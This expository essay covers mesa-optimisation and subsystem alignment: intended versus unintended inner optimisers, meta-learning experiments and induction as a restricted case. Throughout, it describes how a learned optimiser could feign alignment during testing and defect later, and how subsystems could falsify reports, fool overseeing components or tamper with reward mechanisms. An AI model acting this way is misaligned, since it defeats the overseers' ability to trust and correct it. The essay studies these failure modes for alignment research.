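# Intended and unintended optimisers inside learned systems, and induction as a restricted case

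## Subsystem alignment and the two ways of dividing it

Subsystem alignment is the problem of building an intelligent system whose parts do not work against one another or against the whole. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats subsystem alignment as one of four problems facing an embedded agent, which is part of the world it acts on and made of the same material. The other three concern how such an agent makes decisions, how it models a world larger than itself, and how it passes its goals on to a more capable successor.

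Standard models of rational action leave out subsystem alignment. They treat the agent as an indivisible unit outside its environment, like a player in front of a video game. A real agent has parts, some of which may do a good deal of problem-solving of their own, so it can have adversaries inside it as well as outside.

### Optimisers and what they search

In its simplest form, optimisation needs a search space of possibilities, an objective function that scores each possibility, and a procedure that returns a high-scoring one. For a route planner, the search space is the set of routes and the objective might be a short journey. When engineers train a neural network, the training algorithm searches the possible settings of the network's numerical weights, and the objective is performance on the training examples. Demski and Garrabrant apply the word "optimisation" to any algorithm that one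 can naturally interpret as doing "significant computational work" to find something that scores highly. An optimiser is a process that does such work.

The word "naturally" leaves room for judgement. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower definition, under which a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through a set of options and contains an explicit representation of the objective. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether a system is an optimiser, because the definition depends on the algorithm it runs. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle and was found by a designer searching through possible tools, but runs no search itself. Similarly, training optimises image classifiers for low error, but most of them do not optimise anything themselves.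 The wider definition is more useful for subsystem alignment, because a part that searches effectively can do harm whether or not anyone can find where it stores its objective.

The base optimiser is the outer search process, such as a training algorithm, that selects a program or model. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser that the base optimiser finds ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta", to mean one level below). The term covers both intended and unintended optimisers. Each level has its own objective. Programmers specify the base objective, whereas the mesa-objective is whatever objective the search happened to find that gave good results in training.

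In Hubinger and colleagues' setting, a mesa-optimiser is the trained network itself, if that network runs an optimisation process. They warn against picturing it as a small agent somewhere inside the network. They also think of the base optimiser as a plain algorithm, whereas Demski and Garrabrant include outer systems that are themselves agents and create sub-agents to help them.

### Why a search can return something that searches

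A search can produce an optimiser even when nobody is looking for one. Machine learning researchers know that it is easier to write a program that finds a good translation system than to write the translation system by hand. Such a program might find a large body of fixed rules. But if the problem is varied enough and the search strong enough, the best-scoring candidate may be a program that works out each answer by a search of its own. The base optimiser scores results, so it does not favour fixed rules over a searcher that does better. The search space must be rich enough to contain such programs. A space of general-purpose programs is rich enough, but one with only three adjustable numbers is too limited.

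The stock example is natural selection, which can be seen as a search for organisms that reproduce well. Most of the organisms it produces, including plants, follow heuristics that selection fixed in advance. Humans also plan for ends of their own, as when a couple decides not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny, which seems right. It does show that a search without foresight can produce organisms capable of foresight.

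A mesa-optimiser's objective has to be useful for the base objective, at least on the examples the base optimiser checks, or the search would not have selected it. It also has to simplify the problem, since running the same search again would gain nothing. Demski and Garrabrant therefore expect mesa-objectives to resemble good heuristics. If the base objective is to make pizza, the inner optimiser's objective may be to knead dough and chop ingredients. In training, pursuing the inner objective also serves the base objective, but in new circumstances the two can diverge, and a capable inner optimiser will then pursue its own objective.

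So selection alone makes a mesa-optimiser look aligned, without any pretence. A mesa-optimiser can pretend only once it is capable enough to model the process that selected it. Doing well on the tests then serves almost any objective it might have, because a program that fails them gets no chance to achieve anything. It could behave well during testing and defect when it detects that testing has ended, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Demski and Garrabrant state in their introduction that optimisation arising inside the search space will have an instrumental incentive to look aligned. Later they say only that a mesa-optimiser *may* become aware of the base optimiser and *might* then start to perform for its benefit. The later claim is preferable because an incentive has no effect on a system that cannot represent it, and the paper gives no argument that every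 mesa-optimiser can.

### The open problem

Parts of an agent can conflict even when the agent created them deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent whose goal is to save the world and which spends much of its time on the subgoal of making money. To save effort, it creates a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent may then propose plans that appear only to make money but actually destroy the world to make more of it. The outer agent had a good reason for choosing the sub-agent's goal, but the goal lost its connection to the purpose behind it. An agent that builds houses faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. It needs a part that works on stairs but cares about them only as parts of houses. Giving that part the entire goal of building houses would not work, because the part was meant to have a smaller problem to solve.

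Besides these deliberately created optimisers, there are optimisers that a search produces unintentionally. The open problem covers both kinds. In the paper's words, it is "how to have a base-level optimizer that doesn't spin up adversarial optimizers".

Readers raised two objections in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), the blog post from which this part of the paper grew. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that a subsystem must pursue its subgoal without limit. When he writes a post, he tries to make it good and rarely thinks about his wider goals, yet he does not polish every word, perhaps because the subgoal comes with a time limit or permits only familiar strategies. This is a fair reply to the story about money, where the outer agent can set such limits, but it is weaker against an optimiser found by a search, because nobody sets such limits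 in that case.

The commenter nostalgebraist objected that engineers cope every day with objectives that do not quite match what they want. They gave the example of one of their own models, which only chooses which items to show a user, and argued that even a superhuman system in its place could do little damage through so narrow an output. David Manheim answered that the difficulty is being unable to give a subsystem the full objective, whether the subsystem is stupid or clever. His answer shows that the mismatch remains but not that it is dangerous when the output is narrow, so the objection stands on that point.

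### Dividing the problem

Demski and Garrabrant propose two ways to divide the problem of subsystem alignment. One is to consider separately the cases in which the resulting optimisers are "either intentional or unintentional". The other is to study "restricted subclasses of optimization, like induction".

The paper divides subsystems by intention because somebody chooses the inner objective of an intended subsystem and can take care over it. This applies both when people design a subsystem completely and when an AI system explicitly sets up a subgoal. The paper suggests that alignment might not be very hard in these cases, provided one knows how to avoid misalignment by design and how to delegate goals robustly. That is a large proviso, since robust delegation is itself one of the paper's four unsolved problems, but it at least reduces the intended case to a problem already identified. Unintended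 subsystems can arise because, at some point in any hard task, one has split up the work as far as one knows how and has to fall back on trial and error, which produces subsystems whose objectives no one wrote.

The paper gives less explanation for the restriction to narrower kinds of optimisation. It says that nobody understands optimisation in general, apart from methods that amount to finding things one does not understand and seeing whether they work. A narrower task might be easier to analyse. "Benign induction" is first in the paper's list of topics under subsystem alignment, followed by "benign optimization", but the discussion after the list does not return to benign induction. The paper names induction as a case worth studying but does not claim that it is safe.

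The two divisions are independent. Intention concerns how the inner optimiser came about, and the restriction concerns what sort of task the outer system performs, so an inner optimiser can be intended or unintended whether or not the task is restricted. A firm that wants an automated trader may set out to produce a program that plans, or may expect a set of fixed rules and get a planning program from training instead. A weather service searching for a forecasting program may hope for one that runs its own search for good models of the atmosphere, or may get one without having considered the possibility.

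The two divisions also differ in scope. Dividing by intention is supposed to classify every inner optimiser as either intended or unintended. Restricting the task to induction covers only part of the problem, so even a complete solution for induction would not directly address systems that act.

### Induction, hypotheses and a small calculation

Induction is predicting further observations from past ones, and an inductor is a system that does it. The inductors discussed here consider many hypotheses at once, where a hypothesis is any rule that assigns probabilities to what comes next. The prior is the hypotheses' weights before any observation, and the posterior is their weights afterwards. The inductor computes the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what actually happened, then rescaling the weights to add up to one.

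Suppose that a device prints 1s and 0s and that an inductor considers only three hypotheses. Under the coin hypothesis, with prior weight 1/2, every bit is a fair coin toss. Under the constant hypothesis, with weight 3/8, every bit is 1. Under the switching hypothesis, with weight 1/8, the first three bits are 1 and all later bits are 0. The device prints 1, 1, 1. The coin hypothesis gave this sequence a probability of 1/8, and the other two gave it a probability of 1, so the products are 1/16, 6/16 and 2/16. Their sum is 9/16. Dividing by it yields posterior weights of 1/9 for the coin, 2/3 for the constant hypothesis and 2/9 for the switching one. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then

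(1/9 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 1) + (2/9 × 0) = 13/18,

or about 72 per cent.

The three observations have lowered the probability of the coin hypothesis from a half to a ninth. The constant hypothesis is still three times as probable as the switching hypothesis, because both fitted every bit. When hypotheses agree about the past and disagree about the future, their relative probability depends only on the prior. Much of the research on induction therefore deals with the choice of prior, especially the universal prior. This is the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's weighting of all computable hypotheses, in which each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

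An inductor fits the description of a base optimiser well enough. It works through a space of hypotheses and gives most weight to those that predict well. A training algorithm returns one model, but an ideal inductor returns a weighted mixture, so the corresponding worry is that a heavily weighted hypothesis is a mesa-optimiser.

Whether a predictor's output is as narrow as that of nostalgebraist's model depends on what people do with it, so a system that only predicts is not necessarily harmless. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, describes people using an inductor to learn someone's conclusions a year early. They feed it the bits from a sensor whose next bits will come from a person who has spent a year thinking in a sealed room, and it predicts those bits. Anything that controls the prediction can then send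 them a message, including a manipulative one.

A subsystem whose only goal is an accurate map of the world could also go wrong. In the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's post, Garrabrant described how such a subsystem might accept a small loss of accuracy now, distorting the map to trick the rest of the system into giving it more control. It could later use that control to make the world more predictable by destroying whatever is surprising. He called the scenario pretty unrealistic and expected real failures to go in a more random direction.

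### How the problem took shape

The idea is older than its present name. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, Wei Dai raised something similar on the SL4 mailing list on 31 December 2003. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, later described it more fully on the explanatory website Arbital, under the name "optimization daemons". Demski and Garrabrant list that text under 2015, while LessWrong Wiki dates it "probably in 2016".

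Arbital's *Optimization daemons* already contains early forms of both divisions. Yudkowsky does not want heavy optimisation to produce new optimisers "deliberately or accidentally", and among the conditions that would prevent trouble he lists a search space too limited to contain a daemon, however hard one optimises. He restricts the space of solutions, whereas the later restriction to induction limits the task. Induction with the universal prior leaves the space of hypotheses as rich as computation allows, so narrowing the task does not by itself keep optimisers out.

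Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, brought induction into the discussion with his post "What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?" (2016), which argued that agents inside simple hypotheses could come to steer an ideal inductor's predictions. Taylor published two posts on daemons in February 2017, and her text on benign induction, which starts from Christiano's argument, was in circulation by June. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) credits these writings by Yudkowsky, Christiano and Taylor with turning the institute towards subsystem alignment, and counts this among its more significant changes of direction that year. Also in 2017, Garrabrant rearranged MIRI's theoretical work under the four headings that *Embedded Agency* later used. MIRI (2017), in a fundraising appeal that December, still described the remedy as limiting the ways new optimisation subprocesses arise. By the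 time of the posts of late 2018 (the one on subsystem alignment is dated 6 November) and the 2019 paper, the aim had narrowed to avoiding adversarial subprocesses.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, with Garrabrant among its five authors, followed in June 2019. It introduced the word "mesa-optimization" to replace "daemon", which came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the inner optimiser sound too much like a person. Hubinger and colleagues also divided the safety problem into unintended optimisation, where a system optimises though its programmers never meant it to, and inner alignment, where an optimiser is acceptable but may have the wrong objective. This division is similar but not identical to the division by intention, since an optimiser that nobody intended can also have the wrong objective.

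## What makes an inner optimiser intended

An inner optimiser is intended if the designers, or an AI system that creates a part for itself, did something in order to get an optimiser. If the optimiser was only a side effect of what they did, it is unintended, even if it is useful.

Whether an inner optimiser is intended depends on how it arose, so examining the finished program cannot settle the question. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a game-playing system that looks ahead through a tree of possible moves before it scores an action. Its makers built in the look-ahead, so it is an optimiser "by design". An ordinary system with a flexible enough network might learn to run a similar algorithm through training alone. The two programs could be identical, but only TreeQN's optimiser would be intended.

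### Whose intention counts

Demski and Garrabrant attribute the intention sometimes to the AI system and sometimes to people. In their introduction, an embedded agent called Emmy may create optimisers as subroutines "either intentionally or unintentionally", so the intention is Emmy's. When they define a mesa-optimiser, they ask what the programmers wanted.

An AI system can intend an optimiser that the people using the system did not. Suppose a laboratory's AI research assistant writes and starts a second program to bargain with suppliers, without the laboratory knowing that it would do so. It makes sense to count the program as intended, since the assistant chose its objective deliberately and the objective did not arise from a blind search. But this gives the laboratory little reassurance, because the choice was only as good as the assistant's own objective and its skill at passing that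 objective on. Anyone who calls an optimiser intended should therefore specify who intended it.

A plain training algorithm cannot intend anything, because it adjusts numbers to improve a score and has no representation of the kind of program that results. Hubinger and colleagues' paper therefore refers to the programmers' intentions, though it adds that some of its reasoning would still apply if the base optimiser were an intelligent agent choosing to create a sub-agent.

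### Intending the optimiser and intending its objective

Whether people intended a system to contain an optimiser is a separate question from whether they intended the optimiser's objective, so there are four possible combinations. One of Hubinger and colleagues' examples can be extended to show all four. Engineers want a robot that finds doors, so they train an agent in mazes and reward it for reaching a door. During training, all the doors happen to be red.

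| | The planner's objective is to reach a door | The planner's objective is to reach something red |
|---|---|---|
| **The engineers set out to make a route planner** | They write a routine that searches for the shortest path to a door, and it works. | They train a network in the hope that it will plan, and it plans routes to red things. |
| **The engineers expected fixed habits of turning left and right** | Training produces a planner anyway, and it plans routes to doors. | Training produces a planner anyway, and it plans routes to red things. |

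In the lower row, the engineers didn't expect a planner, so they chose no objective for it specifically. "Intended" there can only mean that the planner has the objective they set for the robot as a whole. Engineers who wanted a planner will ask what it plans for, and may test it in a maze with blue doors, but those who expected habits may never think to ask, even if their planner has the right objective.

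An objective can also be bad even when it is exactly the one somebody chose. An agent created the sub-agent that destroys the world to make money on purpose, and wanted it to make money. The sub-agent therefore belongs in the upper left of the table, so an optimiser and its objective can both be intended without the optimiser being aligned.

### Search routines written by hand

The clearest case of an intended optimiser is a search routine that a programmer writes by hand. Strictly, it is not a mesa-optimiser, because no base optimiser found it, unless the programmer's own search for a good program counts as one. Daniel Filan counted it that way in 2021, when he interviewed Evan Hubinger on the podcast AXRP. He imagined writing a bad program to get through a maze quickly. A variable labelled as the utility holds the length of the path, so that longer counts as better, and another labelled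 as the maximiser holds a function that minimises. The program still finds the shortest path, because it minimises the path's length.

Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the labelled one, so somebody who could read the labels but not the code would mistake the objective for its opposite. In Filan's story, the two mistakes cancel out and the programmer gets a quick route. If the programmer had wanted the longest path, the same code would be an intended optimiser with an unintended objective, even though no training was involved.

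According to Hubinger and colleagues, the best programs for Go, chess and shogi in 2019 used a tree search written by people and guided by learned heuristics. They also consider going further, with programmers writing the whole optimisation procedure and only the objective being learned. Building in a strong search might reduce the pressure on training to produce another. The search would then be fully intended, but nobody would have written its objective, which would come from training.

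### Training that is meant to produce a learner

Meta-reinforcement learning is harder to classify as intended or unintended. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, and in the "meta" version the designers want the trained system to be a learner itself. They want an inner optimiser, but they leave the training process, which is also an optimiser, to find it.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) proposed learning a fast learning algorithm from data instead of designing one. They used a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and can serve as a memory. For each trial, they drew a task at random from a family of tasks and let the network attempt it for a fixed number of episodes. At every step, the network received the current state of the task, its last action, the resulting reward and a signal for whether the episode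 had ended. They kept the network's memory through all the episodes of a trial and cleared it before the next trial.

The important choice was to train the network to maximise its total reward over a whole trial, so it could gain by spending early episodes finding out which task it faced. A standard, slow algorithm adjusted the network's weights over many trials, while the fast learning within a trial took place in the network's activity. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the goal of balancing exploration against exploitation is only implicit in this method. Nobody programs the network to explore, but it has to because rewards in later episodes also count.

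The tests included bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several arms, each with its own fixed, unknown probability of giving a reward. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, the trained network scored 6.7 on average, against 5.0 for random pulling and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method that is optimal under certain assumptions. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network scored 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it did as well as the index itself. The network could therefore represent a better strategy than the one slow training had found.

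*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) names two conditions for a trained learner to come close to the best possible strategy: a sufficiently flexible model, and a training procedure that can find the global optimum. The imitation test suggests that the second condition failed. Designers who want an optimiser, and who use a model flexible enough to implement a good one, still get whichever one training finds.

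In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues explicitly stated that they wanted to train a network so that it "comes to implement its own, free-standing RL procedure", where RL means reinforcement learning. In their first experiment, they trained it on 20,000 two-armed bandit problems of 100 pulls each, then froze the weights and tested it on 300 new ones. The best of their networks beat two standard methods, but not the Gittins index. When they withheld reward information, the networks' performance fell to chance, which is good evidence that the networks had been learning from reward within each problem.

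They stress that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained the network. It can learn at a different rate and explore differently, and it adapts to the statistics of the training tasks. They also trained networks on problems where the two arms were linked, so that if one paid out 75 per cent of the time, the other paid out 25 per cent. A learner that relies on this link can find the better arm in fewer pulls. It would presumably go wrong on a machine whose arms both paid well, even though its makers had intended to produce a learner.

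It is less certain that these networks are optimisers than that somebody wanted them to be. Hubinger and colleagues called this research the closest of any to producing mesa-optimisers, but wrote only that the researchers "claim" to have produced networks with learning procedures of their own. Hubinger explained on AXRP that his definition requires an internal search, and that nobody could look inside the models well enough to know whether they were doing one. Scores are weak evidence of search. On the task with 5 arms and 10 pulls, Duan and colleagues found that always pulling the arm with the best average so far, which involves hardly any search, earned 6.6, almost as much as their network. On the long task with 50 arms, the same rule earned only 402.8, less than the network, so the network had learned something better, though not necessarily a search. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues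 tested for planning ahead and took the results as a sign of it, but this was also evidence from behaviour.

The definition may be too strict for such cases. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski distinguishes optimisers that compare many options and pick one (selection) from those that steer a single course of events towards a target (control). Hubinger and colleagues limited their paper to selection, which Demski says "isn't obviously right". A network that shifts towards the better arm as rewards come in could be a controller without doing any search. It might count as an optimiser under the wider definition, which requires substantial computational work towards a high score, though the simplest bandit players seem to do too little work to qualify.

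Adam Scholl's post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, named after one of Wang's co-authors, later drew attention to the work as a case of learning that emerges by itself. One commenter objected that this was "extremely basic RL theory", because when a player cannot see which arm is best, any good policy has to depend on what has happened so far. The objection seems right about the bandits. Nobody wrote the inner procedure, but the researchers had chosen tasks that reward learning, given the network the inputs a learner needs and said in advance that they wanted a learner. These experiments are therefore only weak evidence that optimisers appear where nobody wants them.

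Researchers have continued to try to produce learning algorithms through learning. Lehman (2025), in a commentary in *Nature*, describes work by Oh and colleagues on an algorithm that can create a state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithm. The result is explicitly a learning algorithm, so nobody has to infer from a network's behaviour that it contains one.

### Optimisers that people foresee, and evolution

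Designers may also expect an optimiser without aiming for one. For example, a team might train a single network on a thousand different games and think it likely that training will produce something that plans. But the team wants high scores, and would be just as happy to get them from a long list of rules. If a planner appears, it is unintended by the definition above, even though the team expected it.

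This is the right verdict given the purpose of the division. Intended subsystems looked easier because somebody chooses their objective with care, and this team chose no objective for the planner. Foreseeing a planner still helps, because the team can look for it and test it before anyone relies on it. But an optimiser can be foreseen and still be unintended. Hubinger and colleagues allow for such cases when they describe situations where it is "acceptable" for a base optimiser to find a mesa-optimiser, since a team can accept a planner without having wanted it.

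Evolution intends nothing, so all the optimisers it has produced are unintended. Demski and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that one can see evolution as an optimiser for many things or as no optimiser at all, but they argue that an agent that wanted to maximise reproductive fitness might use a system that looked like evolution. If an experimenter ran a simulated evolution to get intelligent creatures, those creatures would be intended, even if the process matched natural selection in every detail.

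The experimenter would not gain control over the creatures' objectives just by intending to create them. The blog essay *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* gives the example of its own writer, who wants children, out of a liking for them and a vague sense of moral obligation, but does not want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. Selection for reproduction produced a motive that only partly matches reproduction, and this would still be true if someone had overseen the process with a purpose in mind.

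Some definitions of optimisation don't mention intention. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. Builders shut in with their materials and a blueprint form such a system, because if someone removes a wall at night, they put it back the next day. A ball in a valley also forms one, though nobody needs to have put it there and it is far too simple to count as an optimiser in this report's sense.

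Flint also asks how easily a system can be given a new target. A tiny change to a robot's memory can make it put a vase somewhere else, whereas changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once. This matters for intended optimisers because designers need somewhere to set the objective they choose. In a hand-written planner, this is the line of code that specifies the destination. A trained planner may have something equivalent, but its designers may not know where it is.

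### Why one word covers both kinds

The term "mesa-optimiser" applies whether or not anyone intended the optimiser, although that distinction matters. Demski and Garrabrant contrast a mesa-optimiser, which is any optimiser that a search returns, with a "meta-optimiser", which someone designs to produce new optimisers. In these terms, Duan and colleagues' training process is a meta-optimiser, and the network it produces is a mesa-optimiser if it optimises at all. Hubinger and colleagues likewise describe such work as meta-learning that tries to use mesa-optimisation.

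A single word for both kinds of inner optimiser is useful because they share a hazard. Demski and Garrabrant write that there are "two chances for misalignment" instead of one, whether the inner optimiser appears by accident or somebody engineers it. The designers may give the base optimiser the wrong objective, and the base optimiser may then find a mesa-optimiser with yet another objective. Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once someone optimises hard for the measure, can apply at both steps. EleutherAI's *Mesaoptimization*, a short entry by an AI research group, also allows for explicit and implicit routes to a mesa-optimiser and treats the end result as the same.

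### The two conditions on the hopeful claim

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that intended subsystems might not be very hard to align, but they limit this to subsystems and subgoals that someone sets up explicitly. Duan and colleagues intended their learner, but its inner procedure came from trial and error rather than design, so the suggestion does not cover their learner.

Its two conditions were knowing how to avoid misalignment by design and being able to delegate goals robustly. An example from another part of the paper shows what the first could look like. Suppose an agent contains a box that issues rewards based on what is happening in the world. If the agent's goal is to get high output from the box, it has a reason to tamper with the box and will work against each safeguard. Suppose instead that the agent uses the box to score the expected outcome of every plan, and acts on those scores.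 The box then also scores the plan to tamper with it, and there is no reason for that score to be high. The researcher Daniel Dewey calls this second kind of agent an observation-utility maximiser. Demski and Garrabrant write that the problem of tampering "vanishes" under this design.

The designers still have to decide what the box should value, which is a problem of robust delegation. If the agent has to learn what people want, it may find it easiest to change what they want, for instance with a drug that makes them care only about the drug. A good design can thus remove one conflict completely without solving the problem of how to hand over goals. The designers choose which successor or helper to build, but the helper may be far more capable than they are and able to manipulate them.

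### Subgoals and pointers

Demski and Garrabrant think that a designer who replaces the stair-builder with a search may get an unintended optimiser instead of an intended one. The stair-builder is difficult to design because it must pursue stairs only as parts of houses. With a search, no part of the system has stairs as its goal, and the system takes the best of many ways of making them. But a powerful search may return mesa-optimisers whose objectives have no meaning within the system that ran it, and these would have an incentive to act as agents.

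If the stair-builder does have a goal of its own, that goal has to refer to the main one without containing it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this under the name "pointers". The difficulty is in asking a subsystem to "do X" rather than to "convince the wider system that I'm doing X". Suppose the house-building system judges the stair-builder by its reports of finished staircases. The stair-builder can then raise its score by building stairs or by reporting stairs it hasn't built. Its reports will match the stairs built only as long as the wider system can check the stairs themselves. Designers might hope that a clever successor will learn their values, but this does not help with a subsystem, which is useful only because its problem is smaller than the whole.

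In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's post, bfinn saw the same difficulty in business, where middle managers with their own agendas may alter the information they pass up or down the chain. The commenter suggested that firms might have found part of a solution. David Manheim replied that research on such relationships assumes the goal can be expressed as a good metric. This assumption removes most of the pointer problem, so the comparison with firms is more useful for examples of failure than for remedies.

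### Subsystems of unequal strength

Demski and Garrabrant describe a deliberately crude agent with an epistemic subsystem, whose goal is accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem, which acts on the world and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, it may do better by fooling the epistemic subsystem than by achieving anything. Rohin Shah thought the bigger flaw was that the epistemic subsystem cannot observe the agent's actions, since watching them would be the easiest way to tell self-deception from good behaviour. Letting it observe them is a sensible repair, but it works only while the epistemic subsystem can understand the actions it sees.

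Demski and Garrabrant call a design robust to relative scale if it does not depend on its subsystems being similarly powerful. They distinguish this from robustness to scaling up, where a system keeps behaving well as it gets better at optimising, and from robustness to scaling down, where it fails safely when it is less powerful than planned. A system that is safe when it has learned human values precisely might not be safe when it has learned only an approximation of them.

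Generative adversarial networks show that dependence on relative strength matters in practice. One network produces imitations, for example of photographs, and another learns to distinguish them from real examples. Each improves by competing with the other, but training can fail if one becomes too strong. When the judging network rejects every imitation with complete confidence, the imitating network gets no signal about which changes would help. This can happen even though the designers intended both networks and chose both objectives, and it doesn't require either network to deceive anyone.

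Too much strength on the epistemic side can also do harm, and in more ordinary ways than in Garrabrant's story of a subsystem that destroys whatever is surprising. Manheim gave the example of a self-driving car that cannot predict whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour would injure or kill them. The car should not gather data to find out. Similarly, a medical AI should not keep repeating an uncertain treatment just to estimate its effects better. In both cases, the purpose the knowledge serves has to take priority over gathering it.

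Demski and Garrabrant would accept a design that lacks robustness to scale only if there were a strong reason to believe the design will operate at the right scale. An agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting them unless there is a convincing explanation of why it always could.

### Shah's objection

Shah objected that a subsystem need not pursue its subgoal as far as it can. He suggested limiting its time, having it rely on "normal" strategies, or restricting its set of actions. He said one possible reason he doesn't check every word of his posts is that doing so would be a new strategy, and he may judge new strategies by his overall goals rather than by the goal of writing a good post.

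Nobody in the thread answered Shah directly. Manheim told another commenter that one cannot pass the full objective to a subsystem, but this does not refute Shah, who was describing how to work with a partial objective. The most interesting of Shah's three suggestions, the one about new strategies, amounts to a pointer, because the subsystem handles routine work alone and refers anything unusual to the whole agent. The whole agent must then be able to recognise what is unusual and understand it well enough to judge, which again depends on how strong it is relative to the subsystem. A time limit is simpler, but it does little against harm that takes only a moment, such as the car's experiment on a pedestrian. For subsystems that people design in full, these limits still look like a reasonable way to meet part of the first condition.

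Such limits are harder to impose on an intended optimiser that training produces. Duan and colleagues' set-up has a kind of time limit, because it counts reward only within one trial and clears the network's memory before the next. A network with an objective confined to the trial would do well under that training, but so would one with a longer-term objective, as long as nothing it did in one trial could affect another. We could not tell from the scores which objective a network had.

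## How optimisers arise unintentionally in training

Hubinger and colleagues argued that whether training produces a mesa-optimiser, a model that itself searches, depends on the task (the training examples and the base objective) and the base optimiser (the training algorithm and the kind of network it adjusts). They argued from theory because in 2019 they expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those that existed then. Other researchers have since looked for search and planning inside trained networks, and their findings are relevant to parts of the argument.

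### What in the task favours search

Doing a task well means ruling out the many ways of doing it badly. Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. The base optimiser can do the work during training, by tuning fixed rules, or the model can do it at run time, by searching for a good action. In noughts and crosses, simple rules give perfect play, so searching adds nothing. Chess has too many positions for simple rules to give perfect play, but a program can choose a move by looking ahead from the current position.

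A small model makes the argument more exact. Suppose a task contains N different situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and the base optimiser has P bits of work to spend. Finding a model that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits. The remaining bits go into tuning fixed rules and have to cover all N situations, whereas the model can apply its own search in full to whichever situation it meets. Each situation therefore receives

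(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. For illustration, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x². With 20 situations, the best x is 1, which gives 50.5 bits per situation, hardly better than the 50 bits available without any search. With 200 situations, the best x is 10. The entire budget then goes into finding a searcher, and each situation gets 10 bits instead of 5.

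Hubinger and colleagues admit that this toy model makes many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that the situations have nothing in common. A rule that works in one chess position often works in thousands of others, so fixed rules are more useful than the formula implies, and training favours search less strongly.

Search can also be the most compact way to do well on a task. A general method for finding a path through any maze takes fewer bits to write down than a list of every turn through one long maze. A base optimiser that favours simple models might therefore find a general maze-solver even if it trained on only one maze.

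Tasks that involve people may make unintended optimisers more likely. People often act as optimisers, so a model that predicts them probably has to represent optimisation, and it could reuse that machinery to optimise something itself. This could happen even if the task never mentions people, for example when the training data is text that people wrote. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could lower the chance of mesa-optimisers by building many narrow systems instead of one general one.

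### What in the base optimiser favours search

Most training methods improve a network in small steps, so they can reach a model that searches only if performance rises, at least roughly, all the way along some path to it. This may be a serious obstacle, because a partly formed search routine may not improve performance at all. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can carry out depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying another. With k layers, the construction can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, so five layers give 5 steps and eight give 33. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can reach this construction if the examples of step-by-step reasoning are suitably chosen. This removes the obstacle in one case, but in that case someone chose the examples to teach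 search.

The network must also be able to represent a search. A table that stores a separate answer for every input cannot do this. Larger networks can represent more algorithms, and networks with memory can save intermediate results and continue a computation over several steps.

Hubinger and colleagues expect training that penalises long programs to favour search, because a search routine is a compressed form of all the behaviour it produces. If training penalises running time instead, they expect it to favour rules that the base optimiser has worked out in advance.

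### Unintended optimisation and inner alignment

Knowing when training produces a searcher does not tell us what it will search for. Hubinger and colleagues describe the relationship between the two objectives as follows:

θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ is the network's weights and π_θ is its policy, the actions it takes in each situation. The base optimiser picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. The policy is itself the one that scores best on the mesa-objective. The base objective depends only on the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy in training get the same score.

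Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. If training rewards a lit lamp, a model that maximises button presses will do as well as one that maximises lamplight. The base optimiser selects on behaviour, and the two models behave identically, so selection does not favour either one, even though the ten-second delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp.

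Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Several of their examples are cleaning robots. One robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, so it will scatter the dust and sweep again if it gets the chance. Another's is to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust, and it does useful work until it comes across the soil in a potted plant. A third robot's objective is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well only because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, and it will stop cleaning if it learns otherwise.

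Such substitute objectives may take less computation to pursue than the real one. A child who tries to avoid pain doesn't have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, as it would if its only objective were to spread its genes. A penalty on running time might therefore make mesa-optimisers rarer but make those that do arise more likely to have a substitute objective.

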